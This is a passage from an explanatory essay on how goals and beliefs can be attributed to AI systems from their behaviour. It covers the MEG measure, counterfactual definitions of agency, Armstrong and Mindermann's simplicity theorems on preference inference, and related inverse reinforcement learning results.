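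Their framework also contains an exact version of the indeterminacy Dennett found in Ella's case. Suppose a system's first action succeeds nine times in ten, leading to situation X, and otherwise fails, leading to situation Y. The system can't tell X from Y. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. A system that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, since it has nothing left to gain in X. One observer can explain this choice by saying that the system is now certain it is in Y. Another can say that the system thinks X is 90% likely but doesn't care about succeeding twice. The two accounts attribute very different beliefs to the system but give the same predictions about everything it will ever do.

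McGregor and colleagues regard this freedom as a strength, because it reflects Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is a choice. But they acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which attributions are better or more natural, and suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and other resources. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs as pending.

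"Agents and Devices" does not rely on optimality alone, so the theorem is less damaging to it than it first appears. Like the bottle cap's objective, a goal constructed this way has to list the whole policy, so it takes at least as many bits as the device description and gains nothing over it. Such goals get little weight in a universal mixture, and the gridworld's list of four balloons leaves them out. But this means that only the weights separate real agents from trivial ones. If a simple but degenerate pair of planner and reward can match the policy, a preference for short descriptions won't be enough to exclude it.

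## A causal measure of how well a goal predicts a policy

For any deterministic policy, one can write a utility function that rewards the system for doing exactly what it does. The Bayesian comparison gives such goals little weight, but MacDermott and colleagues exclude them by limiting what a goal can be about. The analyst picks some variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and measures how well a goal defined on those variables predicts the mouse's policy. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a score for that predictive fit rather than a probability that the system is an agent.

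### From a goal to a prediction

MEG needs a causal model, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. Such a model also predicts what would happen if someone set a variable by hand. In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability (variable S). It observes which, makes a move (D), and either gets the cheese or doesn't (T). Calculating the MEG of its policy for some utility function takes four steps:

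1. List every level of expected utility that some policy could achieve, from the worst to the best.
2. For each level, find the policy that achieves it with the highest entropy, meaning that its choices are otherwise as random as possible.
3. Work out the average log probability that each of these policies gives to the real system's choices.
4. Take the highest of these averages and subtract the figure for uniform guessing.

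$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the real policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of policies from step 2, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. Because $\Pi_U$ covers every level of expected utility, a system that pursues a goal badly can still count as pursuing it. Taking the most random policy at each level assumes nothing about the system except how well it does.

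Suppose that the goal gives the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies choose each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ is a "rationality parameter". At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the better option becomes nearly certain. The probability of moving towards the cheese is

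$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}}$$

If the real mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction is also 0.8. Then $e^{2\beta}=0.8/0.2=4$, so $\beta=\ln 2$. The average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50$, compared with $\ln\frac12\approx-0.69$ for uniform guessing, and MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69. (The paper labels the predicting policy with an expected utility of 0.8. With these payoffs it is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, but the slip doesn't affect the score.)

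In bits, the two mice score 0.28 and exactly 1. MEG is therefore the number of bits the goal saves compared with the bit map, not counting the bits needed to state the goal. The earlier mouse that went towards the cheese in 95 of 100 choices would score 0.71 bits per choice, or 71 bits in all. Its two-part code saved only 57 bits because it also included the goal and the number of exceptions.

Uniform guessing is the same weak baseline that "Agents and Devices" replaced with a mixture of devices. Against this baseline, a mouse that always turns left scores the full 0.69 for seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the left. It scores 0 if the cheese is on the left half the time, although its moves are still perfectly predictable.

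An observer who has only a record of runs can estimate the score by averaging over those runs instead of using the full policy. This estimate is biased upward in small samples because the calculation fits $\beta$ to those same runs, although MacDermott and colleagues call it unbiased. A mouse that moves at random has a true score of 0, but a single run always gives 0.69 nats, because an infinite $\beta$, positive or negative, fits whichever move the mouse made. After 100 runs, the bias falls to about 0.005 nats.

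### Rescaled, reversed and unreachable goals

Doubling every payoff or adding a constant doesn't change how a utility function ranks policies, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that it doesn't change MEG either. The set of maximum entropy policies stays the same, and doubling the payoffs halves the best $\beta$. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, the result would depend on the scale of the payoffs. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log probability would be −0.13 with the original payoffs and −0.018 with doubled ones, so the mouse would seem more strongly directed towards the same goal only because the units had changed.

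The proof also covers multiplication by a negative number, which turns seeking cheese into avoiding it. A mouse that moves away from the cheese with probability 0.8 therefore scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it, with $\beta=-\ln 2$. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that doing terribly by accident is as hard as doing very well. They add that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar signed measure, where 1 means that an agent makes full use of its capabilities, 0 means random performance and negative values mean worse than random.

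The sign hardly affects compression, since it takes one extra bit to say whether the mouse seeks or avoids cheese, but it matters a great deal for deciding what the mouse wants. Even a signed score wouldn't fully settle that, because a mouse that dislikes cheese could make exactly the same moves as one that wants cheese but misreads its smell. MEG calculates its predictions from the true environment, so it can't represent the second mouse's mistake.

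MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is always between 0 and the sum of $\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over all decisions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the goal, or the only worst one. The maximum is 0.69 nats for one choice between two options, and 27.7 nats for twenty choices among four directions. They interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A longer task can provide more evidence, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

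The causal model matters most in their third result, that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. If nothing the system does changes the expected utility, every policy achieves the same level, and the most random of them is uniform guessing. The goal therefore predicts the system's behaviour no better than uniform guessing does. The barometer's needle scores 0 for "bring about a storm", however well it predicts one. But the needle does affect whether the reading matches the weather. If the model includes that match as a variable, a perfect barometer gets the maximum score for the goal of matching the weather.

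Rajcic and Søgaard argue that unreachable goals are a problem for this approach. In a grid with no cheese, wandering randomly is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so they consider the definition too permissive. They concede in a footnote that MEG is 0 here, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. This seems harmless if MEG measures evidence, because nothing the mouse does in that grid affects whether it gets cheese, so its behaviour can't be evidence that it is pursuing cheese. They also imagine a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes, and suggest that the verdict depends on the formalisation. It does if the goal also covers how the mouse gets there, but if only the ending counts, every policy does equally well and the score is again 0.

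Their example with two mice is harder. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the computation needed to resolve it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could score a single mouse by treating the other's policy as a fixed part of the environment, but the score would provide little information about a mouse whose companion was reacting to it.

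MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about means and ends. Suppose that a system's decisions affect some outcome T only through an intermediate variable S. Then the system's MEG for S, under the best utility function on S, is at least as high as its MEG for T. The proof converts any utility function on T into one on S by giving each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it:

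$$U^S(s)=\sum_t P(t\mid s)\,U^T(t)$$

Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction that follows from the goal on T also follows from the goal on S. A system directed towards some state of affairs next week is therefore at least as directed towards the state of affairs tomorrow that leads to it. This makes it easier to detect goals, because nobody has to look far into the future, but it also means that MEG can't pick out the final goal. If the mouse's moves affect its hunger only by getting it cheese, "get the cheese" will always score at least as well as "stop being hungry".

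### Results on a windy cliff

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. Because the agent makes many moves, the maximum entropy policies account for later consequences, but a single $\beta$ still controls how reliably they choose the better move. The algorithm adjusts $\beta$ until the predicting policy has the same expected utility as the real one.

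MacDermott and colleagues first made a policy choose at random more and more often. Then they kept the policy optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four. For each policy, they calculated MEG for the actual reward and searched for the utility function with the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent utility functions over squares. The table gives the scores in nats and omits some intermediate levels of randomness.

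| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% random | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Random moves lower both scores, as they should. A larger goal lowers the score for the actual reward because more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The slight rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation. With a larger goal, the search still finds a high score because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards reaching only those squares predicts the policy better than the actual reward does.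 So the fitted goal can be narrower than the reward for which the policy is optimal.

With one goal square, the search found a lower score than that of the actual reward. A thorough search should have found at least 37.8, or very close to it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm can get stuck and gives only a lower bound.

Making one move in ten at random cuts the score for the reward from 37.8 to 2.4, although the policy still makes the best move at least 90% of the time. This is probably because maximum entropy policies make a mistake less often when it would lose more reward, while this policy makes mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Allowing for the mistakes beside the cliff requires a low $\beta$, which makes the predictions poor everywhere. The model of errors in "Agents and Devices" has a constant error rate and would do far better. With four directions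 to choose from and a random move one time in ten, it would save about 1.04 of the possible 1.39 nats per move.

The search found a utility function that scored 26.1 for the same policy, more than ten times the score of the actual reward. Someone who took the highest-scoring utility function to be the policy's goal would not recover the reward the experimenters used to build the policy. Both scores are based on the same moves, and the difference between them depends heavily on an assumption about how agents err.

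*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead directly compares an agent's moves in a grid with the optimal policy. This avoids the need to choose a model of errors, but it gives a lower score to an agent that tries hard and plans badly.

### Choosing the variables

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the goal may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, given a rich enough class of utility functions. This is the same problem as with the bottle cap's objective. They point out that it would therefore be of little use to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it outputs. A system's score would also be misleadingly low if it were strongly directed towards something nobody thought to include.

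Their remedy is to define goals on variables that exclude the actions, such as squares in a grid, but this isn't always enough. In a grid without wind, a mouse's position at each step reveals its moves, so a utility function that rewards being in the right square at the right time makes almost any fixed route optimal. The experiments avoid this by keeping each square's value constant over time, which restricts the class of utility functions rather than the variables. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, which would bring back the description lengths that MEG leaves out.

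MEG also requires access to the environment, because one has to know what other policies would have achieved. In large environments the computation may be intractable. The score covers only the situations the policy reaches, so two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment.

Because of these limits, the causal model gives only limited help against the two main objections to compression. It describes how the system's actions affect the world, but the formula represents the system only by its policy. The route-finder and the lookup table from the 25-room mazes have the same policy, so they have the same MEG for every goal. The cheese-seeking and corner-seeking programs also get identical scores as long as the cheese stays in the corner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that methods for reverse-engineering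 a network could address both objections better, but consider these methods too immature for now. They hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

### Systems that would have adapted

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a compression test uses only what a system does. Suppose a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. "It wants to stop the water" predicts the rock's size, but the rock would have been no bigger if the pipe had been wider. They therefore count a system as an agent if it would have changed its policy had its actions affected the world differently.

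The rock is a modest problem for description length. If it could have had any of 1,000 sizes, the coincidence saves about 10 bits, roughly the number needed to pick one goal from a list of 1,024. The rock is a bigger problem for MEG, which doesn't count the bits needed to name the goal and so gives the rock the maximum score. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the description of a system with a single yes-or-no decision is too short to compress, although the system might well be an agent.

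Their example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, and it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants it should choose left. If the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time, it should also choose left, because it will probably slip right, towards the cheese.

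To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" for each ordinary variable, which sets the rule that the ordinary variable follows. The slip probability and the mouse's decision rule are both mechanism variables. An experimenter changes one mechanism, holds all the others except the decision rule fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. The change must last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it.

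Further experiments distinguish ends from means, which MEG can't do. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to how slippery the ice is, which would show that position mattered to it only as a means. But the mouse responds to changes in the cheese's location even though getting the cheese affects nothing else in the model, so the cheese is its end.

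Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal, given five assumptions. One is that agents choose optimally after every intervention, which real mice don't do. Another is that only decisions adapt in the relevant way. That comes close to assuming that adaptation is what makes something an agent, so the theorem supports the procedure more than it supports the definition.

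MacDermott and colleagues, whose paper was inspired by this one and shares two authors with it, object that nothing determines which variables count as mechanisms. If we describe the same mouse without labelling any mechanisms, the procedure no longer finds an agent. They also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer. But they admit that MEG's main drawback is that it may not hold in new conditions, and suggest calculating it on data from interventions. This would distinguish the two maze programs. If an experimenter put the cheese in the corner half the time and down the opposite path otherwise, the corner-seeker would score 0 for cheese and the cheese-seeker would get the maximum. Someone would still have to decide which interventions to include and how to weight them.

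### Behaviour or origin

Whether a system "would have adapted" depends on what one allows to change in response. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. Likewise, a network with fixed weights is generally not an agent on their definition, but the training process that would have produced a different network is. They consider this an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

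Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for a safe recommendation system, which would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions so that it would gain nothing from changing those opinions. They reply that whether the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way depends on where the model came from. If engineers fitted it to past users' clicks, a change in how recommendations sway people would change the data, then the model and then the recommendations, so the system would meet their definition. With a model from a different source it might not, even if it made the same recommendations.

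For a trained network, then, the counterfactual often concerns training, so the test can identify a goal that explains why training produced the network but doesn't drive the network's behavior afterwards. If the cheese had been elsewhere during training, the resulting network would have gone elsewhere, so the test identifies the reward for cheese as the goal of the training process. But the actual maze network often goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

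Some systems can adapt without retraining. A person who hears that two controls are swapped will usually use them correctly, and a route-finder could do the same if it took the layout of the controls as an input. For such systems, the counterfactual is about behaviour over a wider range of inputs than before. A big enough lookup table could pass the same test. There are 24 ways to assign four controls to four directions, so a table with separate entries for each would take about 4,000 terabytes instead of 165. It would adapt to every reassignment, even though nothing in it would set the cheese as the goal. Kenton and colleagues' definition therefore partly answers the objection about unobserved behaviour, but not the objection about mechanism.

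### Fixing the goal or fixing the beliefs

MEG is used to look for a goal, given a correct picture of the environment. Lionel Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that does the reverse, recovering an agent's picture of its environment when its goal is known. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability that the hidden variable takes one of its values and notes when the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must consider the two treatments equally good, which gives an equation relating its estimates of how effective they are. Enough experiments of this kind on an agent that always does nearly as well as possible yield an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its goal.

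The theorem strengthens the case for testing systems under intervention, since a system that keeps succeeding when the world changes must respond as if it knew how the world works. The thermostat fails this test because it makes a cold room colder when wired to an air conditioner. But Levine notes that the theorem does not establish how the agent represents a causal model of the world, or whether it represents one at all. The theorem therefore gives no more access to an operative goal than MEG does.

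Levine also describes two candidate definitions of a goal. The usual one is a utility function. The other, from theoretical neuroscience, is a probability distribution over what the agent would like to observe, and the agent acts to make its observations unsurprising under that distribution. For example, an agent whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C would find being cold surprising and put on a coat. The logarithm of such a distribution is a utility function, so the second definition can express the same preferences, but it also gives the agent a separate reason to seek information. Someone fitting a goal to an agent's behaviour would have to decide whether a detour was an error, as MEG's model would treat it, or an attempt to gather information.

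Neither candidate makes it possible to infer goals and beliefs together from behaviour alone. For example, observing the mice in more mazes won't distinguish the one that avoids cheese from the one that misreads the smell of cheese if the second mouse misreads every smell. Telling them apart by behaviour would require a further assumption about which combination of goal and belief is more plausible.

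## Theorems on recovering goals from behaviour by simplicity

The bottle cap's trivial objective has a counterpart for every deterministic policy $\pi$. If the policy picks action $\pi(s)$ in situation $s$, the counterpart is the reward function

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a=\pi(s)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Following $\pi$ earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it is optimal for some reward. A goal has content only if it takes fewer bits to state than the behaviour it explains, as "reach the cheese" does for the route-finder in the 25-room mazes.

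This doesn't necessarily rule out $R_\pi$, which looks like a list of everything the system does but can also be short. For the route-finder, it could be "one point for making the move that the route-finding program would make", which takes only a few more bits than the program itself. $R_\pi$ is much longer than "reach the cheese" only if the planner's bits aren't counted, as they weren't for the agent models in "Agents and Devices". If they are counted, the comparison is between complete pairs of a planner and a reward, and the sensible pair isn't obviously the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it usually won't be.

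### Three explanations of a tea drinker

Armstrong and Mindermann write $p(R)$ for the policy that planner $p$ produces from reward $R$. A pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with a person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so there is nothing left to predict. The only task is to split the policy into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person pursues it.

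Suppose a customer chooses between tea and coffee on each of 100 days and always buys tea. A simple code lists four planners (take the best option, take the worst option, always buy tea, always buy coffee) and four rewards (+1 for tea, −1 for tea, +1 for coffee, 0 for everything). Naming one planner and one reward takes 4 bits.

| Planner | Reward | Bits | Predicted purchases | Drink the reward recommends |
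|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best option | +1 for tea | 4 | 100 teas | Tea |
| Take the worst option | −1 for tea | 4 | 100 teas | Coffee |
| Always buy tea | 0 for everything | 4 | 100 teas | Either |

All three pairs save 96 bits compared with the bit map. Seven of the sixteen possible pairs fit the record, because "always buy tea" works with any reward, including a liking for coffee.

More observation doesn't settle which explanation is right. Suppose the shop mixes up its labels, and the customer notices and buys the box marked "coffee", which contains tea. This refutes the rule "buy the box marked tea", but not "buy the box that contains tea". However, someone who hates tea and always chooses the option they like least would also switch boxes. Whatever the customer does in a new situation becomes part of the policy, and each kind of explanation can be made to fit it.

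The no-free-lunch result generalises this by showing that, for every policy $\pi$ and every reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$ proves this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the customer's behalf. The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best achievable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, if any reward could be the true one, every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret. One can see why by adding a policy's regret for $R$ to its regret for $-R$:

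$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=V_R^{\max}-V_R^{\min}$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst achievable reward, so at least one of the two regrets must be half the gap or more. A host who serves a customer tea has zero regret if the customer likes tea and the maximum regret if the customer hates it. Tossing a coin to decide guarantees an expected regret of half the gap in either case, and no other choice guarantees less.

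### Why simplicity doesn't choose

People usually escape no-free-lunch results by preferring simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by $K(p,R)$, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and consider three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$, which always returns $\pi$, with a reward of 0 for everything.
- The greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with the trivial reward $R_\pi$.
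- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with $-R_\pi$.

The proof that these pairs are nearly as simple as any other has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the one we would consider correct.
2. Add an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$. The program now produces the policy $\pi$.
3. Add a short instruction that turns $\pi$ into a degenerate pair, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input.

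If the added instructions take at most $c$ bits, then for every compatible pair

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

and the same holds for the other two degenerate pairs. A similar argument covers reversed goals. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then $(-p,-R)$ gives the same policy as $(p,R)$, and the two pairs differ in length by at most $c$ bits. Reversing both parts takes little more than two minus signs.

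The assumption is that the programming language can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that it fails in some languages, such as one that encodes the correct pair as the single digit "0" and makes every other pair extremely long. But it is very plausible in ordinary languages, because the operations are only function calls, comparisons and changes of sign.

Penalizing computing time doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent planner doesn't use its reward and can run as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't remove it either, because each degenerate pair has either a very simple planner or a very simple reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

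The argument so far shows only that the degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair would have to specify the size of this effect in each case. It would also need more bits to specify one view of what counts as rational, since views differ between cultures and even within one person on different occasions. These arguments are reasonable but don't prove the conjecture.

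### What this does to the compression test

The theorems don't affect prediction. All compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so an observer who only wants to know what the customer will buy can use any of them.

However, the shortest predictor may not include the goal we would call the customer's own. This weakens the evidence claim, because her purchases are equally likely whether she likes tea and takes the best option or hates tea and takes the worst. The record provides 96 bits of evidence against random choice but none for liking tea over hating it. An observer who thinks she likes tea must be relying on a prior belief that people mostly choose what they like, which is surely right but didn't come from the purchases.

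The constitutive claim faces a more serious problem. If having a goal consists in one's behaviour being compressible in terms of that goal, the customer likes tea and hates tea to nearly the same degree. Dennett accepted that rival interpretations of Ella could be equally good, but those interpretations made different predictions and shared a general outline. The two interpretations of the customer predict the same purchases and attribute opposite desires.

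Dennett's best defence is that his intentional strategy begins by treating the system as rational, which fixes the planner in advance. If "take the best option" is the only planner allowed, liking tea is the only one of the four rewards that predicts all 100 purchases. But if the planner has to be fully rational, every mistake has to be explained as something the person wanted. The people in the social security experiment would have a taste for paying more when their own number is high. Dennett does allow for false beliefs and lapses, but someone has to decide which choices are lapses, and the no-free-lunch result shows that behaviour alone can't settle that.

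Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make. The compression test can still identify goals given such assumptions, but the assumptions have to come from somewhere else.

### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

The ambiguity about planners differs from the better-known ambiguity about rewards, which remains even if an agent is known to be rational. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh note that no experiment can rule out a constant reward or fix the units of reward, but experiments can separate substantively different rewards. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square X. It might also value square Y a little, and pass through it only when that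 adds no steps. Observing the agent in mazes where X is far and Y is close would reveal how much it values Y.

If experimenters can build any environment they like, Amin and Singh show how to measure any reward that isn't constant:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or cross to the other state in its pair. Its choice shows which state it values more. Repeat with the winners until only the best state is left, and find the worst state in the same way.
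2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$.
3. Adjust $\alpha$ by repeated halving until the agent is indifferent. On a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the state is then worth $1-\alpha$.

One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. With 100 states, it takes about 7 environments to identify the best state, another 7 to identify the worst, and 7 more to determine every other state's value to within 0.01.

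But the method works only if the agent chooses what it values most. If it always chose what it valued least, the same 21 environments would give a precise measurement of its values with the order reversed, and the data would not reveal the error.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse which wrong assumptions about planning are harmless. Suppose an observer assumes that an agent picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $\beta$ is the rationality parameter and $Q$ is the option's long-run value. One of their lemmas implies that getting $\beta$ wrong does little damage. If the real $\beta$ is half the assumed one, the observer infers a reward half the true size, which still ranks all policies correctly. The same lemma implies that mistaking a perverse agent for a rational one does the greatest possible damage,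 because it reverses the ranking.

Many real mistakes about planning fall between these cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This suggests that normative assumptions can be useful without being exactly right, though someone has to judge what counts as an improvement.

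Recent work confirms both limits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that, when an agent's noise follows a known rule, even unlimited data from one environment determine its reward only up to a potential, a number attached to each state that the agent gains on entering and loses on leaving. For example, a bonus of 5 for entering the tea shop and a penalty of 5 for leaving cancel out over any visit (ignoring discounting), so they change no choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed decision rule is wrong, the method still gives a well-defined reward, but this fitted goal may not be the agent's operative one.

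Some of this ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to copy the agent. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a constant reward is compatible with an agent's policy. The constant reward makes every policy optimal, so someone who plans with it might choose a policy that earns nothing. But planning with a reward for which the observed policy is the only optimal one loses nothing, because it reproduces a policy already known to be optimal. The trivial reward $R_\pi$ has this property, so it works for imitation, but it gives no guidance to someone who wants to do better than the agent.

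### Would the argument also defeat physics?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against relying on simplicity would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by splitting them into laws and initial conditions, much as the theorems split a policy into a planner and a reward. In a degenerate version of the physicists' split, the initial conditions could be empty and the laws could read "then exactly these events happen", or the initial conditions could contain all the events and the laws could do nothing. Both versions are only slightly longer than the shortest correct theory, since they can use that theory to generate the events. Kokotajlo argued that if such versions don't discredit the use of simplicity in physics, the similar planner-reward pairs shouldn't discredit its use in inferring preferences.

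Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict what happens and what would happen under other conditions. That corresponds to learning the policy, which he and Mindermann take as given. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need the split to answer hypothetical questions, because under the law "exactly these events happen", publishing nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing.

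Armstrong's side is stronger on this point, for a reason another reader gave. Physicists can observe initial conditions and vary them, so they see the same laws at work on many inputs. If a law predicted the same events whatever the conditions, the first experiment that varied them would refute it. But nobody observes a person's reward, or gives the person a new one to see how the planner's output changes, so the record contains one output of the planner and none of its inputs.

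This also suggests that the difficulty would ease when an experimenter can change the stored goal. In the route-finder, replacing the destination and watching what happens shows that the program isn't indifferent to what is stored there. The experiment doesn't settle the goal's sign by itself, since a program that minimises a number could equally be described as pursuing a low cost or as perversely avoiding a high reward. That ambiguity seems merely verbal for a route-finder, but it wouldn't be for a being that could be pleased or disappointed.

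Kokotajlo's other objection is better. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, and the shortest way to produce the policy might be to run the correct planner on the correct reward. The correct pair would then be the shortest, and each degenerate pair would be slightly longer because it contained the correct one. The proofs are consistent with this possibility. So is the complexity of human biases, because a complicated pair can still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour.

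Armstrong replied that the correct pair also specifies which choices are mistakes, whereas the degenerate pairs make this trivial. He compared the correct pair to a compressed file containing two pictures, which should be larger than a file containing only one of them. Kokotajlo pointed out that this begs the question, because if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the correct planner and reward, the information about mistakes adds no length. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to derive this information from the policy, but thought that the lack of any known method was evidence against it.

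The conjecture that the correct pair is much longer is therefore unproven. But Kokotajlo's hypothesis wouldn't help the compression test much even if it were true. If the correct pair were 10 bits shorter than the reversed pair, a simplicity prior would favour it by about a thousand to one, but switching to an equally sensible programming language could change the difference by more than 10 bits. Kokotajlo is right that one can add a double negation to any theory. In physics this is harmless because the doubled theory has the same practical consequences. A reversed pair of planner and reward also makes the same predictions, but a helper who acted on its reward would do the opposite of what the correct reward calls for.

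### Predicting people and helping them

Another reader objected that a simplicity prior might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about the world. Dennett adopts the intentional stance to predict behaviour, whereas Armstrong adopts what he calls the preference stance to find out people's preferences so that someone can satisfy them. On his view, an AI system could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational without being wrong.

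It still feels natural to say that a friend wants to exercise but is lazy. Armstrong's explanation is that evolution gave people machinery for understanding one another, which makes certain interpretations easy for them even though those interpretations take many bits to write down. In the same way, "Thor is angry" is easy to grasp but more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism.

The distinction between the two purposes is sound, and the tea drinker illustrates it. But the theorems don't support the further claim that there is no fact about preferences. They show that a policy and a preference for short descriptions don't determine a reward, which leaves open that something else does.

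Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing the mechanism behind a choice would help identify the goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She might want to win money and think she is ahead because of the cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he is ahead because of his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same call.

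Internally, one algorithm estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Someone reading the code could therefore tell what Alice wants, even though her move doesn't reveal it, provided that the variable called "chance of winning" is accurately named. This is a good reason to keep the evidence claim and look inside the system, but it is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's view that preferences are only an interpretation.

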